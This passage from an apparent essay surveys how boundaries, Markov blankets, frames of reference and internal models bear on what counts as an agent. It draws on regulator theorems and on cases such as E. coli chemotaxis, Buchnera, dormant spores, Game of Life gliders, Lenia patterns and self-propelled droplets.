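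The Lorenz attractor is a more doubtful success. In this system, a single point circles on one side for a while and then crosses to the other. The algorithm labels the point as the object when it is on the left and as the environment when it is on the right. Beck and Ramstead interpret this as one object changing phase. But a single point has no inside, so the result suggests that an algorithm designed to find objects will find them even where we wouldn't look for any.

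They also tried a simulation in which particles gather into something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane. They allowed for eleven objects, and the algorithm found five: the disordered starting state, and an earlier and a later stage of both the membrane and the nucleus. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing labels. A biologist would probably say there was one cell with two main parts.

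So a thing can have a boundary even if its matter is replaced, and Friston's reason for excluding the flame fails. But Beck and Ramstead don't claim their labels have metaphysical significance. They consider a label good if it helps us predict things and describe them briefly. They also admit the present algorithm can't be relied on for prediction, because it treats every influence as linear and loses track of the labels when it has no new data. They hope to fix this, but for now the algorithm doesn't meet the standard they use to justify it.

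Their approach also changes what we should say about the cubic metre of air. If labels can follow matter, we could follow the original molecules as they spread through the room and say that the air still has a boundary, though a scattered one. We can rule out this boundary because it is useless. Once the molecules have mixed with the rest, knowing which ones started in the cube does not help us predict how the air will behave.

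### Leaks in each direction

Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, proposes a way to measure how good a boundary is. His examples of boundaries include cell membranes, garden fences and national borders. He divides the state of the world into the environment $E$, the interior $V$ (for "viscera"), a passive boundary $P$ that the environment mostly controls, and an active boundary $A$ that the interior mostly controls. He calculates each part from the complete state of the world, so the parts can move with an organism such as a grasshopper.

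Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the leaks in each direction separately:

$$\text{Infiltration} = I\big(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1};\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$

$$\text{Exfiltration} = I\big(P_{t+1}, E_{t+1};\, V_t \mid A_t, P_t, E_t\big)$$

Infiltration is how much knowing the environment helps predict what the system will do next, when the system's own present state is already known. Exfiltration is how much knowing the system helps predict what the environment will do next, when the environment's present state is already known. To cover a longer period, one can take the average or the largest value of each.

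Suppose someone is asleep in the room with the doorbell and the outside lamp. The street is noisy half the time, and when it is, the noise comes through the wall and wakes her half the time. Nothing else wakes her. If the bell is silent, our uncertainty about whether she is about to wake is 0.81 bits. Finding out whether the street is noisy reduces it to 0.5 bits on average, so the infiltration is 0.31 bits. If nobody in the street can hear her, the exfiltration is zero, and information passes through the wall only inwards.

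This measure handles the slow-cooling wall better than the test of independence at a single moment. If we know the current temperatures of the wall and the room, the street's temperature doesn't help us predict the room's temperature a moment later. Critch's wall therefore has no leak, although we can still learn something about the room's present temperature from the street's.

Critch's definition of a living system requires both low leakage and a boundary and interior that make decisions to keep the arrangement going. His view is close to edbs's, though he avoids the word "agent" because he thinks many living systems aren't very agentic. He also allows organisms to open their boundaries. Two paramecia can open up to exchange DNA, and neither violates the other's boundary if each does so by its own decision.

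Critch's measure still depends on choices. A reader doubted that every feature of a boundary belongs on one side, since both the inside and the outside might control it, or neither. Critch would assign it to whichever side has more control. We also have to choose which possible histories of the world to include. If the street is always silent, no noise comes through either a paper wall or a brick one, so they score equally well. To tell them apart, we have to include histories in which somebody makes a noise, even if nobody ever does.

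### Maps and territories

Critics of Friston's work on Markov blankets think it hides choices like these. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues distinguish two things called Markov blankets. Scientists use a *Pearl blanket*, a feature of a statistical model, to work out which variables matter to a calculation. A *Friston blanket* is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and its surroundings. They accuse Friston and others of moving from the first to the second without an argument, as if a feature of the model had to be a feature of the world.

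Bruineberg and colleagues use Friston's simulated soup as their example. Friston found a blanket in a table of influences and treated it as part of the soup itself. But the table included only chemical influences, and they find no justification for leaving out the physical forces between subsystems. They also think it unsurprising that the blanket looked like a membrane, because when influences act only over short distances, whatever is connected to the inside tends to be next to it.

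We have to choose what counts as the inside before we can find a Markov blanket. When a blind man uses a cane, vibrations travel from the pavement through the cane and his hand to his brain. If we count only his brain as the inside, his hand is the blanket and the cane is part of the outside world. If we count his hand as inside too, the cane is the blanket. Both divisions satisfy the equations, so we can't use the equations to determine where the man ends.

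According to Bruineberg and colleagues, supporters of the free energy principle therefore face a dilemma. They can treat blankets as useful tools, but then blankets don't settle any philosophical questions about agents. Or they can add assumptions about which blankets are real boundaries, but any philosophical conclusions would then depend on those assumptions, which need a defence of their own.

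In one of the 35 commentaries published with *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, the commentator replied that we shouldn't expect a general theory of agents to give each agent a single boundary, and that a theory can rely on extra assumptions without being arbitrary or a mere tool. Andy Clark had already welcomed the idea of multiple boundaries in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*. He holds that the blankets of living things are neither unique nor fixed, and that this supports the view that a mind can extend beyond the skull. On his view, the man with the cane isn't a problem, because he really does have more than one boundary.

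Bruineberg and colleagues show that a Markov blanket in a model doesn't guarantee a boundary in the world, but it can still be evidence of one. Once we have chosen the variables and what counts as inside, it is a matter of fact whether the inside and outside are independent given the blanket. If the inside is a room, for example, we can open a window and see that the independence is lost. But this gives us no reason to think that the things we find this way are agents.

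### Four choices of frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the point from boundaries to agency as a whole. They work on reinforcement learning, which trains programs by rewarding them, and they argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference. They consider four properties that are supposed to be essential to agents, which they take largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each depends on a frame:

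- Individuality depends on where we draw the boundary, as with the man and his cane.
- Whether an action comes from the system depends on which variables we treat as causes.
- Having a goal depends on which goals we allow. We could say that a rock has the goal of staying where it is, and it would be very successful.
- Adapting depends on what we count as a change. A thermostat that reverses its rule when someone rewires the heater has adapted, but we could also say that it has followed one longer rule all along.

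An enactivist would resist the claim that a boundary depends on the observer's choice of frame, since a cell repairs its membrane whether or not anyone is watching. But Abel and colleagues make a claim about measuring agency, and one can hold that every measurement requires a frame without thinking that choosing the frame creates the agent.

### The lectern and the telephone call

If almost anything can count as having a goal in some frame, we need a way to choose between frames. Daniel Dennett offered one in his essay *True Believers* (1981), a strategy he calls the *intentional stance*. We assume that a thing is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants.

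Applying this strategy to a lectern gains us nothing. We might say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we already knew that it would stay. The strategy is much more useful for predicting people. Dennett imagines a Martian who can predict the motion of every particle on Earth, and a human who overhears a woman on the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can predict this too, but only with a vast calculation, and the human's success would look like magic to him.

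Dennett concludes that the Martian would be missing something real. The pattern is visible only to someone who takes the intentional stance, but it is there whether or not anyone does. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he connects this to compression. A pattern exists in data if we can describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. Beck and Ramstead use much the same standard to choose between blankets.

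Under this standard, agency is a matter of degree and depends partly on what we want to know. The human's prediction is very useful if we want to know who is coming to dinner, but useless for working out the temperature of the car's engine.

### Which machines can hold beliefs?

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting Systems as Solving POMDPs*, propose a stricter test. They don't ask whether it is useful to attribute beliefs to a system, but whether one can do so consistently. To interpret a machine, we assign a belief to each of its internal states. When the machine receives an observation and moves to a new state, the belief we assigned to the new state must be the one that Bayes' theorem gives. If $q_m(h)$ is the probability that the machine assigns to $h$ in state $m$, and it moves to state $m'$ after observing $o$, then for a fact $h$ that doesn't change, we need

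$$q_{m'}(h) = \frac{q_m(h)\,p(o \mid h)}{\sum_{k} q_m(k)\,p(o \mid k)}$$

where $k$ runs over all the possibilities.

Suppose a bag of marbles is either nine-tenths red or nine-tenths blue. Someone repeatedly draws a marble, shows it to a machine and puts it back. The machine starts at 0, adds 1 for red and subtracts 1 for blue. We can interpret 0 as the belief that both kinds of bag are equally likely, 1 as 90 per cent confidence that the bag is mostly red, and 2 as about 99 per cent. This interpretation is consistent because each red marble multiplies the odds that the bag is mostly red by nine, as Bayes' theorem requires.

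A simpler machine remembers only the colour of the last marble. When every marble comes from the same bag, the only consistent interpretations make the machine completely certain about the bag from the start, whatever it sees. Interpreting it as 90 per cent confident in a red bag after one red marble is inconsistent, because a second red marble should raise its confidence to about 99 per cent but leaves its state unchanged. That interpretation becomes consistent if someone picks a new bag at random before each draw, because earlier marbles are then irrelevant to the present bag.

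The beliefs we can attribute to a machine depend on which world we interpret it as being in, but we can't attribute whatever we like. To count as an agent for Biehl and Virgo, a system must also act in the best way given its beliefs and some goal. They define an agent as a system together with an interpretation of it as solving a *POMDP* (partially observable Markov decision process), a problem of choosing actions with incomplete information.

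Consistency alone is a weak requirement. We can interpret a rock next to the bag as certain that the marbles are mostly red, since no evidence can change a belief held with certainty. If we also interpret it as having a goal that every action serves equally well, it acts perfectly. Dennett's answer to the lectern example applies here too, because the interpretation doesn't help us predict anything about the rock.

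### Is the choice of frame arbitrary?

A passenger sitting on a train is moving at zero kilometres an hour relative to her seat and perhaps a hundred relative to the track. Her speed depends on the frame of reference, but it isn't arbitrary, and choosing a different frame wouldn't prevent a crash. In any given frame her speed has one correct value, and a simple formula converts it into the value for any other frame.

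Agency resembles speed in that it can be measured once a frame of reference is chosen. Here the frame is a boundary, a set of variables and a range of possible histories. Given those, Critch's infiltration and Biehl and Virgo's test both give definite results. But nobody has a formula for converting results from one frame to another, as there is for speed. If one person says that a man's cane is part of him and another says that it isn't, they can't use a formula to show that they agree about the underlying facts.

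Many of those facts don't depend on the frame, though. If a cell's membrane bursts, its enzymes disperse, even if a biologist has chosen to ignore the membrane and treat the whole pond as one system. We can choose whether to ask what would happen if we punctured, moved or warmed something, but our choice doesn't change the answer. This is one reason to care about the causal properties that Demski found missing from Wentworth's blankets, since we can't predict the effect of a puncture from a correlation alone.

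The choice of frame matters most where several frames are about equally useful. Any frame that helps us predict a grasshopper's jumps will treat the grasshopper as one thing that responds to shadows, and we gain nothing by treating a rock that way. An ant colony is less clear, because we can predict some events by treating the colony as the agent and others by treating each ant as one. The thermostat is also unclear, because the result of Kenton and colleagues' test depends on whether we include its designers.

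## Does surviving disturbance require a model of the outside?

A cell dies if its membrane bursts, whichever frame a biologist has chosen, and many things in the wild could burst it. If the cell can keep its membrane intact only by tracking those things, then a self-maintained boundary always comes with an internal model, and the two features that edbs lists are not independent. This conclusion follows from edbs's argument from survival, which holds that anything that persists in a changing environment has to observe it and learn about it. Two readers in the 2024 discussion doubted this.

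One reader asked for a citation. A couple of years earlier, this reader had looked for the mathematics and followed hundreds of enthusiastic citations back to one section of one of Friston's papers. The section contained a single example, which didn't obviously generalise. edbs agreed that a formal proof would be valuable but thought the point was clear enough to assume without one.

The other reader, a self-described sceptic about active inference, imagined a species of bacteria living in an extremely uniform and stable environment. Over time, these bacteria would lose all their machinery for observing and learning about the outside. They would still regulate their own chemistry and reproduce, so it would be odd if a theory of self-maintaining things no longer covered them.

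edbs could answer that the argument starts from a changing environment, which these bacteria don't have. But then its conclusion holds only for things whose surroundings change in ways that threaten them. The bacteria would still face disturbances of another kind, because their proteins break down and their chemical reactions speed up and slow down at random. These disturbances come from inside, so a model of the outside is no help against them.

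Several theorems seem to support the claim that surviving *external* disturbances requires a model of them, but "model" has different senses in these theorems, and they rest on assumptions that a cell may not meet.

### Every good regulator

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to show that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates. In their set-up, a disturbance $s$ occurs, the regulator responds with $r$, and $s$ and $r$ together determine an outcome $z$. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible by minimising its entropy.

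Suppose the water around a cell is equally likely to have too little salt, the right amount or too much. The cell can take in salt, do nothing or pump salt out. If it always chooses the matching response, the salt inside is always right and the entropy of the outcome is zero. If it responds to high salt only half the time, the inside is too salty on one occasion in six, and the entropy rises to 0.65 bits. The best simple regulator therefore follows a fixed rule:

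$$r = h(s)$$

Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because the rule $h$ maps the system's states to the regulator's responses.

Despite its title, the theorem covers only some good regulators, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. It requires a regulator to be simple as well as good. A cell with two equally good salt pumps could use either one at random and regulate just as well, but its response would no longer be a function of the salt level.

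The rule can also be trivial. If the cell's wall were so tough that salt made no difference, the best response to every salt level would be to do nothing, and this constant rule would also count as a model under Conant and Ashby's definition. By the same definition, a hard rock that does nothing in response to the weather has a model of it. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) deny that following a deterministic rule is meaningful evidence of having a model.

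In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth complains that the theorem's original paper may have the most misleading title and summary of any mathematics paper he has seen. People usually build models to reconstruct the values of a system's variables, but the theorem doesn't require a regulator to do that.

Wentworth's repair adds a delay and a bottleneck. The regulator receives some data and has to store what it needs before it learns which decision it faces. Suppose a woman looks out at the street in the morning and writes a note, which will be her only information that evening. If her only decision is whether to salt the steps, she can just write "salt" or "don't". But if someone might ask her to bet on ice at any odds, she has to write down the probability of ice. When a bet is worth taking only above a probability of 0.25, she should decline it at 0.2 and take it at 0.3, so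 she can't write the same note for both. If the possible decisions are varied enough, the smallest note that always lets her choose well contains the probability of each possible state of the street, given what she saw.

This is a model in a much more ordinary sense, and the delay is the same one used in edbs. Whether the result applies to a cell depends on how many uses the cell has for a stored signal. If the signal has only one use, as with the note about salt, the cell can store an instruction instead of a description.

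### Keeping time with the environment

Engineers have a related result called the *internal model principle*. According to this principle, a controller that fully counteracts a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever produces them. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out what one version of it assumes. We can illustrate the assumptions with a greenhouse whose heater runs on a timer:

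1. The sun affects the greenhouse, but neither the greenhouse nor the timer affects the sun. The timer and the greenhouse affect each other, because a thermometer can reset the timer.
2. However things start, the greenhouse eventually reaches the right temperature range and stays in it.
3. Once it is in that range, the timer runs by itself and ignores the thermometer.
4. By then, the state of the sun fixes the state of everything else.

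Suppose every day is alike and we count the environment's states as the 168 hours of the week. The timer has only 24 positions. Let $\mu$ match each hour of the week to an hour of the day, so that Monday at three and Tuesday at three both correspond to three on the timer. The timer is a model because it moves in step with the week:

$$\mu(\text{next hour of the week}) = \text{next position of the timer after } \mu(\text{this hour})$$

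Baltieri and colleagues show that we can interpret such a timer as having beliefs. When it stands at three, it "believes" that the time is three o'clock on one of the seven days. An hour later it "believes" that the time is four o'clock on one of the seven days, which is what someone reasoning correctly from the first belief would conclude. This reasoning is very limited, because the timer never uses an observation and none of its possible beliefs overlap. Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth assumption hard to motivate. Without it, the timer still models the whole arrangement of sun, greenhouse and timer, though not necessarily the sun alone.

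Some cells do contain something like a model of the outside. Cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, have a chemical clock that keeps running in constant light. In 1998, Ouyang and colleagues tested the clock's value by mixing strains whose clocks ran at different speeds. Strains with fast clocks took over the culture when light and darkness alternated every 11 hours, and strains with slow clocks took over when they alternated every 15. In 2004, Woelfle and colleagues found that strains with a working clock outcompeted strains with a broken one when light and darkness alternated, but not in constant light. These results fit the case of the imagined bacteria in a uniform environment, since a model of the outside is useful only if the outside changes. But both experiments measured competition, and a strain that loses to a better-timed rival may still survive alone.

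The third assumption is the main obstacle to applying the principle to cells in general. Baltieri and colleagues note that this assumption fails for a controller that corrects errors in the presence of noise, which must keep reacting even when it is on target. Molecules in a cell constantly jostle one another, so most of a cell's regulation has to be of this kind.

### Beliefs for thermostats and doorstops

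Virgo and colleagues avoid these assumptions by asking what beliefs an observer could consistently attribute to a regulator. They start with a *good set*, which contains the combinations of agent and environment states that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if some of these combinations form a *regulating set*, which the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. Success can concern the environment, as with a thermostat, or the agent itself, as with an animal that has to keep its body warm.

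Suppose a heater warms a room by one degree a minute when it is on, and the room cools by one degree a minute when it is off. After each minute, a thermostat turns the heater on if the room is below 20 degrees and off otherwise. We want the room to stay between 18 and 22 degrees. If the room starts at 18 or 19 degrees with the heater on, or at 20, 21 or 22 degrees with the heater off, it never leaves this range. These five combinations of temperature and heater state form a regulating set, $R$.

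To find out what the thermostat believes in state $x$, we collect all the environment states $y$ that go with $x$ in the regulating set:

$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x,y) \in R \,\}$$

When the heater is on, the thermostat believes the room is at 18 or 19 degrees, and when it is off, at 20, 21 or 22. These beliefs change as they should. If the heater is on and the next reading is not below 20, the room must have gone from 19 to 20. The thermostat turns the heater off and now believes the room is at 20, 21 or 22 degrees, which is true but less precise than it could be. Virgo and colleagues allow a system to forget in this way, as long as it never rules out something that might be true.

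They prove that an agent is a good regulator if and only if we can attribute such beliefs to it, together with goals that it always believes are satisfied. The proof is short because staying in the regulating set and having consistent beliefs are the same condition. However, the beliefs depend on the observer's choices. The thermostat would also keep the room in range if it started with the heater on at 20 or 21, or off at 19. If we add these combinations to the regulating set, "on" means only that the room is between 18 and 21.

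As an informal corollary of their theorem, Virgo and colleagues say that every system that regulates itself well must have a model of its environment. They apply the theorem to a doorstop, which has only one state and does its job by existing. Under the theorem, the doorstop has one belief, which never changes whatever happens to the door. A rock that lasts through a storm has the same kind of belief about the storm, so this sense of "model" seems too weak for what edbs needs.

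Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue and determine what she does next. They think many systems fall between the two, but they don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is. A cell could be anywhere in this range. Their theorem also assumes that everything is deterministic and requires the agent to stay within its limits forever, which no real cell does.

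### What choices reveal

Richens and colleagues prove a more demanding result about agents that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of steps. If an agent's probability of reaching each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible, then anyone who can watch its choices can work out how its environment behaves.

Suppose a lever delivers a pellet with probability 0.3, and we don't know this number. We ask a robot to press the lever 50 times, and we accept either of two results. It can push a red button first and then get at most $k$ pellets, or push a green button first and then get more than $k$. If $k$ is 5, a competent robot pushes the green button, because it is likely to get more than 5 pellets. If $k$ is 25, it pushes the red one. The robot switches at around 15 out of 50, which tells us that the probability is about 0.3. For a true probability $p$ and goals of up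 to $n$ steps, the error in our estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

This task has 101 steps, counting the button, the presses and the results separately. With $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate is off by no more than about 0.07. Longer goals reduce the error, so an agent that can handle very long goals must encode an accurate model, even if it usually fails.

The researchers also tested this on a simulated agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained the agent on random movements and repeated the experiment ten times. The agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The model they recovered from its choices was still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agent mastered longer goals.

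A second theorem limits the first. If an agent only has to bring about the right result in its next step, its choices can be optimal without revealing anything definite about the probabilities. Richens and colleagues conclude that such an agent doesn't need a world model.

The first theorem doesn't apply to a cell. Nobody can give a bacterium an arbitrary goal, and staying alive is only one goal. The theorem also assumes that every state of the environment can be reached from every other, but an organism that dies can't return to any of its earlier states. edbs's argument is about this kind of event.

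*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. This may not bring the result much closer to cells, because it has an odd consequence, which Cifuentes points out. Even an agent that sees nothing has to know the probabilities to be optimal. It can be optimal by making one informed choice at the start, like choosing the right button, and then moving at random until it succeeds. This works because the goals concern the real states of the world and there is no penalty for taking a long time. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

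None of these theorems shows that a cell needs an internal model, meaning states that carry information about the outside and that the cell uses in acting. The theorem that applies most easily to cells also applies to objects such as doorstops. To find out what things need to survive disturbance, we have to look at examples of things that do.

### Six things that last

Three of the cases below are bacteria, two are moving patterns in *cellular automata* (the grids of cells that Langton studied), and the last is a swimming oil drop.

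| System | Persistent boundary | Self-maintained boundary | Interior | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, a memory of recent concentrations |
| *Buchnera*, which lives inside aphids | Yes, inside its host | Partly | Yes | Very little |
| Dormant spore | Yes | Not while dormant | Yes | Yes, a running total of nutrient signals |
| Glider in the Game of Life | Until something hits it | Yes | No | No |
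| Robust pattern in a continuous automaton | Yes, through many collisions | Yes | Unclear | At most a brief trace |
| Self-propelled droplet | For a while | Hardly | Yes | Only in a very thin sense |

### A memory of a few seconds

*E. coli* swims fairly straight for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second and sets off again in a new direction. If conditions are improving, it tumbles less often, so it travels further in good directions than in bad ones. To do this, it has to compare the present with the recent past.

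Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland demonstrated this in 1972 with *Salmonella*, a close relative. They suddenly mixed the bacteria into a solution with a higher, uniform concentration of the nutrient serine. For a while, the bacteria swam smoothly, as if heading up a gradient. A cell that compared its front with its back would have found no difference. In 1986, Segall, Block and Berg glued *E. coli* to glass by the flagellum, so that the motor turned the cell instead of the flagellum, and gave the bacteria short pulses of a chemical that attracts them. They worked out from the motor's responses that the cell compares the concentration over the last second with that over the three seconds before.

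The memory consists of small chemical tags called methyl groups, which enzymes attach to the cell's receptors and remove again. In a simplified version, let $c$ be the logarithm of the concentration outside, $m$ the number of tags and $a$ the activity of the receptors, which makes the cell tumble:

$$a = m - c, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = k\,(a_0 - a)$$

If the concentration stays constant, the number of tags changes until the activity returns to its normal level $a_0$. Then $m = a_0 + c$, so the number of tags records the concentration. If $c$ rises steadily at a rate $g$, the number of tags lags behind and the activity settles at $a_0 - g/k$, so the cell tumbles less than usual for as long as the concentration keeps rising.

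This meets both conditions for an internal model, because the tags carry information about the outside and the cell uses them to decide when to turn. In the terms of the internal model principle, though, it models only a constant concentration, since the tags stay constant when the concentration does. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth observes that biologists describe *E. coli* as keeping an internal model of the world and making decisions, but the models they write down are simple dynamical ones. The two equations above are of this kind, and they show that the bacterium has a memory but not that it has anything like a map.

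The cell also doesn't need the memory to stay intact. Mutants that can't follow gradients grow well in a shaken flask, where the food is the same everywhere. In a pond, they would presumably find less to eat, so the memory helps a bacterium survive in some places but not others.

Other disturbances threaten the membrane directly. When rain dilutes the water around *E. coli*, water rushes into the cell and can burst it within moments. Channels in the membrane open when it stretches, letting out dissolved substances until the pressure drops. Levina and colleagues found in 1999 that mutants lacking one of the two main kinds of channel survive such a shock, but most of those lacking both die. Each channel both senses the stretching and responds to it, so information about the rain travels no further than the boundary.

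So a cell can survive a serious external disturbance without a model of it. The channel is enough because the membrane stretches at the moment the cell has to respond. In a gradient, no single reading shows which way the food lies, so the cell has to store something. This supports edbs's point about delays, but only for disturbances that a system can't deal with as they happen.

### Bacteria in a nearly uniform environment

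*Buchnera* are a real counterpart to the imagined bacteria that lose their sensing machinery. They have lived inside the cells of aphids for perhaps 200 million years, and aphid mothers pass them on to their offspring. They make amino acids that the aphid can't get from plant sap, and the aphid supplies most of what they need.

In 2000, Shigenobu and colleagues published the genome of *Buchnera* from the pea aphid. *Buchnera* has about 580 genes, while its relative *E. coli* has roughly 4,500. *Buchnera* lacks most of the genes that regulate other genes, including those for the two-part systems that many bacteria use to detect a change outside and switch genes on or off in response.

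In 2003, Wilcox and colleagues tested whether *Buchnera* had lost the ability to respond. They exposed it to nearly lethal heat and measured the activity of all its genes. *Buchnera* still has more than 20 of the genes that *E. coli* uses against heat, but the activity of only five of them changed, and only slightly. Most of the stretches of DNA that would switch these genes on had decayed or disappeared.

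This is close to what the sceptical reader predicted. *Buchnera* has a boundary and a lot of internal activity, and it has persisted for a very long time while losing most of its ability to sense the outside. It probably hasn't lost all regulation, since an enzyme's product can also regulate the enzyme without switching any genes on or off, but that kind of control mostly responds to conditions inside the cell.

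The drawback is that *Buchnera* depends on its environment staying the same. Dunbar and colleagues reported in 2007 that some pea aphids carry *Buchnera* missing a single letter of DNA, which stops a heat-protection gene from responding to heat. These aphids had few or no offspring if they were briefly exposed to heat when young. In cool conditions, they reproduced better than aphids whose *Buchnera* could still respond.

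edbs could say that *Buchnera* isn't much of an agent, because the aphid does the work of keeping it alive. There is something to this. *Buchnera* lacks the genes for making the main lipids of its own membrane, so it only partly maintains its boundary and only partly meets the requirement of autopoiesis. The aphid, meanwhile, does respond to the outside, and its movements help keep conditions around the bacteria steady. But this reply gives up the claim that whatever persists has to observe and learn. It replaces it with the claim that *something* has to, and that the thing that observes may be different from the thing that persists.

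### Spores that add up signals

When food runs out, the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* can turn into a spore, a dry and nearly inert cell inside a tough coat. A spore can survive for years without food, and it survives as a rock does, by being hard to damage. Its boundary persists even though the spore does nothing to repair or maintain it while dormant.

A dormant spore has to wake at some point to grow, but it might starve if it wakes at the first trace of food. Kikuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Electrochemical potential enables dormant spores to integrate environmental signals*, watched thousands of individual spores under the microscope while giving them pulses of nutrients too short to wake most of them. A spore starts out with a large store of potassium ions, and some of these flow out with each pulse, changing the voltage between the spore and its surroundings in small steps.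 When enough potassium has gone, the spore wakes up. The researchers could change how readily the spores woke by altering the flow of potassium with mutations and chemicals.

The outflow requires no metabolism, because the bacterium stored the energy for it before becoming dormant. If each pulse of food released a fifth of the potassium that must leave before a spore wakes, the spore would stay dormant through four pulses and wake at the fifth. The fourth and fifth pulses are identical, so a spore that reacted only to the present would respond to both alike. The remaining potassium is a record of how much food the spore has encountered, and the spore uses this record to determine when it wakes, so the record is an internal model.

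Unlike the membrane channels in *E. coli*, which protect a boundary without any stored information about the outside, the dormant spore stores such information but does nothing to keep its boundary. The spore's model helps it survive in the long run by making it more likely to start growing when there is enough food, but doesn't help it get through the years of waiting.

### Gliders and sturdier patterns

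The Game of Life is a cellular automaton invented by the mathematician John Conway. Each square of a grid is live or dead. At each step, a live square stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead square becomes live if exactly three are. The best-known moving pattern is the *glider*, a group of five live squares that changes shape at each step and, after four steps, regains its original shape one square further along a diagonal. It moves because different squares become live, so, like a candle flame, it persists while its material is replaced.

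In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Randall Beer (2014) treats the glider as a simple self-maintaining thing. He divides the possible disturbances at its edge into those that destroy it and those that don't, then maps how it reacts to each one it survives. He takes this map to be everything a glider could "know" about its immediate surroundings.

Adding a single live square can destroy a glider, depending on where it goes. A glider can be drawn as three live squares in a row, with a fourth above the right-hand square and a fifth in the row above that, over the middle of the three. If we add a live square two places above the top one, the added square dies at the next step and the glider carries on as before. If we add it directly above the top one, the pattern grows to nine live squares within three steps and becomes symmetrical about a diagonal. The rules preserve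 this symmetry, and a glider doesn't have it, so the pattern can never turn back into a lone glider.

The glider also has no interior. It always fits in a three-by-three block of squares. The outer eight are the middle square's only neighbours, so they form a blanket separating it from everything else. But a glider always has exactly five live squares, so the middle square can't vary while the outer eight stay fixed. By edbs's standard, the glider is all blanket, like the rock, though it moves and continually rebuilds itself.

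A boundary can therefore maintain itself without an interior, let alone a model of the outside. edbs could fairly reply that the glider lasts only because most of its world is empty, so it is another thing that persists because its surroundings are uniform.

In *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata Using Diversity Search*, Gautier Hamon and colleagues looked for patterns that could survive more disturbance. They used Lenia, a continuous automaton in which each cell has a value between 0 and 1 and responds to a wide area around it. They added obstacles that destroy any part of a pattern that touches them. A learning program then adjusted the rules and starting pattern, favouring combinations in which a compact pattern travelled further through randomly placed obstacles without falling apart.

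The search regularly found such patterns. When one hits an obstacle, it loses part of its edge, changes shape, regrows and often moves off in another direction. Many also survived disturbances that hadn't occurred in training, such as changes of scale and random failures to update some cells. The same local rule applies at every point of the grid, and nobody added a sensor, memory or controller to the patterns.

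These patterns are a better test of edbs's claim than the glider, because their surroundings do vary. While a pattern is deformed, its shape carries information about the obstacle and affects where it goes next, so it could be said to have a very short-lived internal model. But it isn't clear that the information lies behind a boundary. Each cell in Lenia responds directly to others some distance away, so a blanket has to be as thick as that distance to separate an inside from an outside. The patterns are often not much wider than this, so the blanket may take up most of the body. The learning program experienced many obstacles and passed on a rule that makes patterns resilient, but the patterns themselves don't get better at avoiding obstacles as they meet more of them. They therefore satisfy at most edbs's requirement of observing, and not the requirement of learning.

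### Droplets in a maze

Chemists have made oil droplets that seem to search for a target. In 2010, Lagzi and colleagues filled a small maze with an alkaline solution, put a source of acid at the exit, and then placed a droplet containing a fatty acid at the entrance. The droplet moved to the exit, usually by the shortest path.

The acid spreads through the maze and is most concentrated near the exit. It changes how the fatty acid behaves at the droplet's surface, so the surface tension differs between the side facing the exit and the side facing away. This difference sets the liquid in motion and propels the droplet towards the higher concentration of acid. The acid's diffusion in effect marks the route through the maze, so the droplet only has to follow the gradient at each point.

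Droplets can do some other things we expect of bacteria. Čejková and colleagues reported in 2014 that drops of decanol, an oily alcohol, move towards salt. The drops followed the stronger of two gradients, reversed direction repeatedly when the researchers moved the salt source, and carried chemicals to it.

A droplet's boundary persists because oil and water don't mix. In some droplets, such as one that Martin Hanczyc and colleagues described in 2007, a reaction at the surface also produces soap-like molecules that gather there. This is a small step towards making a boundary, but the reaction uses up the droplet's fuel, which isn't replaced. The liquid inside circulates, so the droplet has an interior, and the direction of the flow carries information about the gradient and helps the droplet move. On the definition used for bacteria, that might just count as an internal model.

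The bacteria in Macnab and Koshland's experiment responded to a sudden change in concentration, even though the new concentration was the same on every side, because they still had a record of the earlier one. A droplet in the same situation has no difference in surface tension to push it and no record to compare with the present. A bacterium that follows a gradient to food can use the food to rebuild its membrane, but a droplet gains no fuel by reaching the acid at the exit of the maze, so getting there doesn't help it last.
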